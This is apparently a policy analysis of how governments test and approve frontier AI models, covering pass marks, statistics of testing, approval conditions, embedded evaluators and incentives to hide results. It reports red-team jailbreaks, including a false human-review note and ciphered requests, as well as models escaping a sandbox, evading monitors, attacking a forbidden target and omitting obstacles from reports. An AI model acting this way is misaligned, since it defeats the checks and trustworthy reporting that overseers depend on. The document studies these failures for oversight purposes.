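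With a published pass mark, a developer can check whether it is likely to pass before it applies, and officials have less freedom to treat companies differently. However, each company writes its own question bank, so 90% may be easier to reach at one company than at another. Some of the companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, also helped draft the standard.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The standard allows as few as 20 questions on endangering someone's physical or mental health, which is 1% of a 2,000-question bank. A model that gave harmful answers to all of them would lose about one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. Setting a separate minimum score for each serious risk would fix this, but each risk would then need enough questions to support a separate conclusion.

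### Required safeguards

A regulator can also require specific protections, such as filters, account checks, security for the model's weights, and staff on call at night who can switch the model off. Inspectors can check whether these exist even when people disagree about how dangerous the model is. The White House accord works roughly this way, though the companies write the standards for their own controls.

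Some official advice leaves even more to the company. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies advise a company to do a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to go ahead only when its leadership is satisfied. Two companies with the same evidence but different tolerance for risk could therefore make opposite decisions while both following the advice.

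A list of required safeguards goes out of date as attackers find new methods, and a company can have everything on the list and still be easy to attack. A regulator can reduce these problems by requiring a result instead, for example that experts find no universal jailbreak in 300 hours. Safeguards are a poor basis for approving the publication of a model's weights, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove many of the safeguards.

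The government can combine these limits by using compute to choose which models to test, capability results to choose which safeguards a model needs, and a pass mark to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Approval then depends mostly on the pass mark, so it matters how many trials the mark is based on.

### How many trials does a pass need?

Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and a filter blocks all *n* attacks. If the filter's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time, which is about 3/*n*.

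| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a filter with a 1% failure rate gets this clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can only just exclude a failure rate of 1%. A filter that fails 0.9% of the time would also pass all 300 about 7% of the time. For good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the regulator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

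The same problem affects tests for dangerous capabilities, where a lack of success is the reassuring result. A model that can complete an attack 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. A rule that approved any model with no success in ten attempts would therefore approve more than a third of the models with this ability. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 29 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 29 attempts would cost about $4,900, so money is not the main reason to stop at ten.

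Results in the middle are even harder to use. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the limit were 10% or 50%, the regulator couldn't be sure which side of it the model was on. The regulator has to decide in advance whether to approve models in such cases, which puts the risk of error on the public, or reject them, which puts it on the developer.

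#### Adding a safety margin

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a single engineer's proposal for machine-readable licences, counts uncertainty against the developer. It scores each system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must clear the threshold. This rule is sensible for quantities that testers can count. Turning something like alignment into a score out of 100 is harder, and a confidence interval doesn't make a poorly chosen score meaningful.

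China's refusal test shows how adding a margin would reduce the number of failures allowed. The pass mark of 95% allows up to 15 failures in 300 questions. A model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95% would pass about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 95%, the regulator could allow no more than 8 failures.

But this stricter rule would also reject models that are above the limit. One with a true refusal rate of 96% would fail about 85% of the time. With 3,000 questions and the same standard of confidence, the same model would pass more than 80% of the time. A longer test lets the regulator be strict with models below the limit without failing so many above it. Automatic marking makes longer tests practical for refusals, but they are much less practical for a cyber range where one attempt takes many hours, or for a laboratory study with volunteers.

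Allowing repeated tests also weakens a pass mark. On the Chinese content test, a model with a true rate of 89% would reach the 90% pass mark on a sample of 1,000 questions about 17% of the time. If the developer could draw five samples and submit the best, the chance of passing would rise to roughly 60%. A rule should fix the number of attempts in advance and require the developer to report all of them.

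All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the model will face. A tester may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one request than from the first few. Attackers also don't pick their prompts at random. Once someone finds a prompt that works and posts it online, thousands of people can copy it, so a filter that failed once in 3,000 varied trials could fail every time they use that prompt.

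### Limits on risk itself

Some older industries set their limits directly on the probability of harm. In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

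This kind of limit addresses what the public cares about. It also lets a regulator compare different kinds of danger and judge whether another safeguard is worth its cost. Some AI bills also refer directly to harm, defining a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

Flight tests cannot show that an aircraft will fail only once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take three billion flight-hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft in constant use. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of parts and the backups in the design. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a fault in a new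 flight-control system, but two crews were unable to do so.

#### Why AI lacks the failure data

An AI model has no parts with known failure rates that an engineer could multiply together. A developer can put two filters around the model, but a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other, so the filters don't fail independently.

The operating record is also too short. If a certain kind of model caused no catastrophe in three years, the 3/*n* rule would put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about one catastrophe a year, which is too high to be reassuring. Even that calculation assumes that the models and the people who misuse them stayed the same for three years. In practice, developers replace their models within months, and attackers, unlike aircraft parts, learn from each other and look for new weaknesses after the old ones are fixed.

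Airlines count flight-hours, but AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring failure rates. The same model could look better or worse depending on whether its failures are counted per conversation, per user or per hour of an agent's work. Companies have also lacked a common definition of a failure. The October practices from the US agencies help a little. According to the National Law Review, they define near misses, and they define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If companies report incidents under the same definitions for several years, regulators could begin to estimate rates for the more common failures, but they would still have to rely on judgement for the rare, catastrophic ones.

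A developer can still estimate the expected number of deaths from parts, for example by multiplying the number of people who would try to make a biological weapon by the chance that the model gives them decisive help, the chance that they then succeed, and the number of deaths if they do. If each of the first three figures could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The estimate can show which assumption matters most and belongs in a safety case, but it is too uncertain to be the only reason for approving or refusing a launch.

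#### Comparing with what already exists

Many developers consider how much risk a model adds, called its marginal risk, instead of estimating the total. Anthropic made such an argument about Claude Fable 5 when it said that less capable models could find the same software flaws. A similar principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one.

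The limit depends on what a model's risk is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, and competitors' models. If a rule allows each model to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can rise substantially without any launch breaking the rule. For example, if ten successive models each increase the risk by 5%, it ends up 63% higher than at the start. A regulator could prevent this by fixing one baseline, such as the tools available in a certain year, and measuring every later model against it.

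### A limit that developers cannot read

In the voluntary American framework, the cyber threshold is classified, and under the order in the Federal Register, the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a developer can decline to join the framework but can't opt out of the National Security Agency's assessment, and might not hear the result. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as arguing that a company doesn't volunteer to have its model labelled as covered.

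The little that outsiders know about the limit comes from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Models with published weights seem to be left out, and companies that make them did not know whether they could submit one. On 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

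A secret limit causes practical trouble even for a developer that wants to comply. Shortly after the order, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised developers to start assessing their models' cyber capabilities internally. But a company that does this still can't interpret its score, because it doesn't know the limit or whether its tests resemble the government's. It also can't tell whether removing one skill would bring the model under the limit, or whether an update has pushed the model over it since the last review. By contrast, Southern Nuclear had the acceptance criteria for its Vogtle reactor in its licence and could work towards them for years.

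Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training on it and denies hostile states a detailed list of the attacks that worry the NSA. Both reasons apply much more strongly to the test questions than to the definition of a covered model or the kind of skill that counts. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the definition, the kind of skill tested and the score that decides approval.

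Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise in which officials keep the cyber tests classified but publish a compute or capability screen and update it as models change. Developers would then know whether to expect a review. They still wouldn't know whether they would pass, but that matters less when the review is voluntary and the government can't block a launch. If Congress made the review compulsory and let the government block launches, a company that failed would need at least a classified explanation and someone independent to hear its objection.

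### After approval

A test result supports approval only for conditions like those in the test, so the regulator should list those conditions in the approval. A regulator can restrict who uses the model, what they use it for, which tools it can reach and which filters must stay on. The Commerce Department did this informally when it cleared Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners only. In Saparning's scheme, a regulator can approve a system on condition that it keeps fuller logs, gives a human a veto or undergoes an early reassessment. The certificate lists these conditions and an expiry date, and the regulator can suspend it after a serious incident.

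Some approval conditions are hard to enforce. If testers gave a model up to 100 million tokens for each attack, the approval could cap customers at the same amount, because they didn't test what the model could do with 500 million. But a customer could save the model's notes at the limit and continue in a new session. The cap would have little effect unless the developer monitored work across sessions and accounts.

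#### Which changes should reopen the review?

Existing rules differ on when a company must review a model again. The Chinese standard requires the company itself to reassess its model after "important" updates and keep the records, but it does not define "important". Under the EU code, signatories are expected to update their model report when they have reason to think its safety argument no longer holds, for instance because further training, new tools or more computing during use has changed what the model can do. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months.

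The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also set a numerical limit: a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This limit is easy to apply, but fine-tuning can restore abilities that a developer removed, and it typically needs only a tiny fraction of the original computing.

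A better rule would set requirements by the kind of change. New training alters the weights, so the developer should repeat the tests that decided the approval, even if the training run was short. If the developer adds a tool, such as internet access or code execution, the model should be tested with that tool. If the developer greatly increases the tokens a model can use on one task, the model should be tested with the larger limit. If the developer loosens a filter or opens a restricted model to the public, the regulator needs new evidence about safeguards but can keep the old capability results. The developer could list corrections to the user interface in a periodic report. The FDA sorts changes to approved drugs in a similar way, requiring approval in advance for major changes and an annual report for minor ones.

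Quick repeat tests will miss some important changes. If a model's true success rate doubled from 30% to 60%, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview might suggest, a tester would need about 42 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. With ten attempts on each version, a tester can detect a very large jump but can't conclude that nothing changed.

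Some events should reopen a review even if the developer has changed nothing, such as someone publishing a universal jailbreak or an agent breaking out of its permitted limits while working for a customer. An expiry date on the approval helps with slower changes, such as users gradually learning to get more out of the model.

The terms of approval also have to cover what happens during the new review. After an update, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep customers on the approved version until the regulator has reviewed the new one. This doesn't help with a newly discovered jailbreak, because the approved version is the one with the problem. The regulator then has to choose between restricting a product that people already rely on and leaving it on sale with a known weakness.

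## How do developers prepare for a government check?

Developers prepare by testing the model themselves, choosing the version that outside testers will examine, and leaving time to fix the problems those testers find. The American and British schemes are voluntary, so each developer decides how to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of fixes that took months of work with government testers. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, only four days after UK AISI finished testing it.

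### Before the testers start

Developers start by making an agreement with the testers, preferably long before the model is finished, so that they don't spend a short testing period negotiating terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have had such agreements with CAISI or its predecessor since 2024 (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's work with the two institutes began as consultations and grew until testers had access at several stages of a model's development.

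The developer then runs its own tests to find out how dangerous the model may be before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), versions of Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before employees could use them as coding agents. Even then, OpenAI restricted their use at first.

Next, the developer chooses a checkpoint and freezes it, which means it stops training that version and records the filters, tools and settings around it. If the developer freezes the model early, it may keep training and launch a more capable version than the government saw, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Freezing late leaves little time to fix problems. One compromise is to let testers learn on an early version and save some of their time for the final one.

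Developers also need to secure the access they give outside testers. For Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, limits on network and tool use, stronger encryption of the weights, and extra monitoring. Part of the security risk comes from the model itself. During external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

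Before the official test, a separate team should rehearse it by attacking the model. The people who built a safeguard have usually thought hardest about the attacks they designed it to stop, so they are likely to miss others. OpenAI uses its own attack teams, automated attackers and outside firms for this. One firm, Gray Swan, tested whether instructions hidden in files and web pages could hijack Astra. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

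The developer also has to record how it tested the system. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluation record should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. A safety case then connects these records to the decision to launch.

Written evidence can change after launch. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. Six days later it clarified how its alignment tests related to the model's training, and on 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. An inspector should therefore keep a dated copy of what the developer submitted.

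### What the 2025 tests found and how companies fixed it

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with CAISI and UK AISI. The quickest repair came after CAISI successfully attacked ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

Testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took much longer. UK AISI started attacking them in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, which helped them work out why an attack had failed.

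Teams from UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some faults were in the product's settings and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product to fix some of them, corrected the way it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its filters.

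Towards the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and it argues that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost access before finishing the same work. That is plausible for an attacker with one account, but less so for one with many.

Government testers attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In one attack, they got material past the filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic gave the testers the filters' live scores so they could see whether changing an attack helped, and the teams spoke every day during critical periods.

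Both companies had an interest in describing a successful collaboration. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement by NIST (2025) support the general account but refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The posts are good evidence that government testers found real faults, but weaker evidence of how many faults remained at launch.

### Retesting the version that customers will get

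A repair can fail or cause a new fault, so testers need to test the repaired version. After UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI was unable to run proper tests of that version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

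The developer can't predict how long retesting will take, because it doesn't know what the testers will find. A one-day software fix can fit into a fixed launch schedule, but three months of work on safeguards can't. The launch date therefore has to be flexible, and the developer should decide before testing which findings would delay it.

### Repair or training for the test?

A developer that learns how its model failed can fix the underlying fault or train the model until it passes that particular test. Either approach improves the model's score on the same questions.

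Government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic says it fixed this by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than just teaching the filters to recognise that encoding.

Training a model on a test's questions can make the test unreliable. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the model on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, as well as the public training questions. A high score on the test questions could partly reflect memory. Anthropic replaced its chart of public test scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not used in training. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to deceive anyone, but a regulator who had used the public questions would have learned little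 about the model.

The best way to tell whether training has fixed a problem or the model has only memorised the tests is to keep some tests out of training. For Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it had not used to create training data. It also built a "honeypot" test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model extremely hard hacking problems and leaves an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding software. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI says it penalised cheating in other training tasks but did not build training exercises to match this test.

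This is fairly good evidence that Astra had learned something more general than the answer to one test. But in UK AISI's simulation, Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than Sol did. A fix can therefore work in one unfamiliar situation and fail in another, so independent testers should design some of the retests.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to launch

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

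OpenAI first measured Astra's abilities with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

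By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. Afterwards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears unauthorised. The company warned that this system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

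The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient. It disclosed some unfavorable test results at launch. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. In another test, with the safeguards off, Astra tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

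### The Astra update that OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI cancelled its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported it had planned for October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its tasks and what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

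This is the clearest example of a launch plan that allowed for delay. GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercially important model, failed internal tests, and OpenAI waited nearly two months to release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. However, it is hard to tell what standard OpenAI applied. GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the fault had become small enough or OpenAI had become more willing to accept it.

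OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on Tuesday 17 November. UK AISI had finished testing it the previous Friday, which left one full working day to deal with the findings. The institute tested a version without the usual cyber protections, so its work was more useful for rating the model's ability than for repairing the safeguards. OpenAI separately noticed that jailbreaks had become easier and made a late change to when the model refuses high-risk requests.

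The company also used several private testers, whose results differed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz notes that the security evaluator Irregular found no improvement in cyber ability over GPT-6 Astra, whereas UK AISI placed the new model at the frontier. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress, but Sequitur Research found large improvements. A developer that relied on one tester would have missed these disagreements.

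In its launch documents for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic also reported results from UK AISI's cyber-range tests alongside five of its own evaluations.

### Release in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access later. If something goes wrong, fewer people are exposed and the developer can withdraw the model more easily. If the model is very good at hacking, security teams can also use it to fix their systems before attackers get access to the model.

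The preview of GPT-5.6 that the US government requested in June 2026 was a first stage of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had already shown officials the models' capabilities and its launch plans, and it told them which partners were taking part.

OpenAI staged Astra's release by both time and capability. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers would follow "in the coming days". The most advanced cyber features went to a much smaller group of testers, with wider access for defenders planned later. OpenAI tightened access further for GPT-6.2 Astra, and only users with separate approval get fewer refusals on cyber requests.

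A first stage that lasts a few days gives defenders little time to repair anything. Some faults may also go unnoticed until thousands of strangers start looking for jailbreaks, because trusted partners have less reason to attack the safeguards. Restricting the most dangerous features for longer offers more protection, as long as ordinary users can't unlock them. Either way, the first stage works as a safety check only if the developer has decided what would keep the release from moving to the next stage.

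### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work at an AI developer for weeks or months and can examine its internal systems as well as the finished model. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give these evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of such a check. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI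 said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first group of assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which does not promise employee-level access.

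#### What they may see

The terms differ between assessors. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's work is narrower than the assessment it proposed in October. Goodfire will monitor training runs with tools for studying a model's internal workings.

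Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics raised similar points. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. The NPR report, reposted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), adds that if an employee contacts Apollo's assessors without prior approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which gives employees who want to report a problem without telling management good reason to stay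 silent.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, which is a reasonable concern when the same few organisations work for several developers. But that concern is a better reason for rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest than for letting the company choose which employees assessors interview.

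Access is also of limited use without enough time. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

#### What they may publish or stop

After the July pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in later evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the November programme's rules for publication, disclosure delays and disputes. Transluce intends to report to the public as well as the company.

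Press accounts of the November terms don't mention any power to stop a launch. Assessors who found a serious fault would have to persuade OpenAI to delay, or rely on public pressure once they could publish. OpenAI could modestly improve the terms by promising not to launch until the assessors have confirmed its repairs to any serious faults they found. It would still control the launch, but the public would no longer have to take its word that those faults had been repaired.

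### What preparation costs a small developer

The published accounts of preparation come from very large developers and contain little information about cost. The most useful figure comes from OpenAI, which says it did more than 5,000 hours of biological safeguards testing across three campaigns in 2025, in addition to its work with UK AISI. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is nearly three years of work for one person, or about three months for all the staff of a ten-person company. OpenAI also has the running cost of monitoring all of Astra's tool use for unauthorised behaviour, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a "significant compute cost".

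These figures show the effort OpenAI chose to make, and a small developer might need much less. Its model may be less capable, and a company that builds on another developer's model can reuse some of that developer's evidence. But a small developer with a dangerous model still needs secure computers for testers, specialists who understand biology or hacking, and enough money to survive a delayed launch. If governments made inspection compulsory, they could reduce the first two needs by lending secure facilities and providing shared test software. A company with only one product would still find a two-month delay much harder to survive than OpenAI did.

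## Why would a developer hide results or game the tests?

A delayed launch costs a developer money, so a company that finds a serious problem just before release has a reason to hide it. Whether hiding it is profitable depends on how likely the regulator is to find out and on the consequences if it does. Volkswagen, the drug maker Ranbaxy and Boeing all misled American regulators. There is less evidence of such conduct by AI developers. Meta entered a special version of a model in a public ranking in 2025, but there is no publicly proven case of a developer deceiving a government's safety testers.

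### When concealment pays

Concealment pays when

G > p × F

where G is what the company gains by launching on time, p is the chance that the regulator detects the concealment, and F is the penalty.

The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* of the AI Act, the percentage is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, and the fine applies to companies that supply misleading or incomplete information as well as to those that break the Act's other rules. If turnover is steady, 3% of a year's turnover equals 36% of one month's (0.03 × 12 = 0.36).

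Suppose a 30-day delay would cost the company 10% of a month's revenue because some customers would choose a competitor. The fine, equal to 36% of a month's revenue, deters concealment only if the chance of detection is above 0.10 ÷ 0.36, or about 28%. If the delay would cost 40% of a month's revenue, the fine alone never deters concealment, because even a company certain to be caught would lose less by paying the fine than by delaying.

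A fine deters concealment better if a company that gets caught also loses its launch. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper about reports by AI agents, uses a version of the inequality in which detection cancels the gain and brings the penalty. If we leave out the cost of writing the report, concealment is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection, p, is above G ÷ (G + F), where G is the gain and F is the fine.

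| Cost of a 30-day delay, as a share of a month's revenue | Detection needed if the company only pays the fine | Detection needed if it also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 22% |
| 20% | 56% | 36% |
| 40% | No chance is high enough | 53% |

A regulator that catches cheating before launch can deter it with a lower detection rate than one that catches it a year later, after the company has earned money from the system.

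These figures assume the maximum fine. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and keep the fine proportionate, so a company may expect to pay less. If it expects half the maximum, the 28% in the table becomes 56%. Fast growth can have the same effect. If a company's current monthly revenue is twice last year's average, a fine based on last year's turnover is worth at most 18% of a current month's revenue. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies, which can be much harsher relative to revenue. A company with €60 million in annual turnover could lose three months' revenue.

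For large developers, American state penalties are much smaller. California can fine developers with annual revenue above $500 million up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For these developers, $1 million is less than 2.4% of a month's revenue. Illinois' new law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Greenberg Traurig. A company could be fined for several violations, but one fine of this size would not deter a company that expects a delay to cost 10% of a month's revenue.

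### Costs beyond the fine

A company caught cheating often loses much more than the fine. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US civil and criminal penalties for cheating on emissions tests, but the Los Angeles Times (2017) put the scandal's total cost at about $21 billion, including repairing or buying back vehicles. If an AI company's total losses were also about five times the fine, concealing results to avoid even a delay costing 40% of a month's revenue would be profitable only if the chance of detection was below about 23%. The multiple could well be lower for AI, since an online service has no vehicles to repair or buy back.

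Regulators can also keep a product off the market. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission act before formal proceedings begin to stop a company from making a model available in an emergency. The Commission must find a likely breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If the blocked model would have brought in 10% of the company's revenue, six months off the market would cost the company 60% of one month's total revenue, much more than the maximum fine.

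People harmed by a model could sue, and the hidden test results would help their case. Governments and large customers might stop buying from the company. Prosecutors can also charge individuals, which matters because the inequality treats the company as one person, while in practice an engineer or a manager decides whether to leave out a result. An engineer who gains little from an early launch may be unwilling to risk prison for it, but a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may be more willing.

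Large penalties give a company that has already hidden something a reason to keep hiding it. Volkswagen employees kept deleting computer files even after the company had admitted cheating, according to FOX 9's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to evading U.S. pollution rules*. Regulators can reduce this problem by imposing much lower penalties on companies that come forward themselves.

### Ways to game an inspection

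The simplest way for a developer to game the tests is to withhold bad results. It can run an evaluation many times and submit only the reassuring runs. FDA inspectors look for this kind of omission at drug plants.

A company can also submit one version and release another, for example by loosening the filters after the test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that companies can also game some requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group, by randomly mixing versions. Suppose a safeguard must block 90% of hacking requests and 90% of requests about biological weapons. One filter blocks 99% of the hacking requests but only 85% of the biological ones, and another does the reverse, so each fails the test. If the company randomly assigns one of the two filters to each conversation, it blocks 92% of both kinds on average and passes. An attacker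 can then keep opening new conversations until one has the filter that is weaker on biological weapons.

A developer can use weak elicitation to understate a model's abilities without making a false statement. For example, if it set a low token limit for its own runs, it could truthfully report fewer successes than the model is capable of. An inspector would find it hard to prove that the developer set the limit to lower the score rather than to save money on computing. The model may also underperform without the developer's involvement, which is a separate problem.

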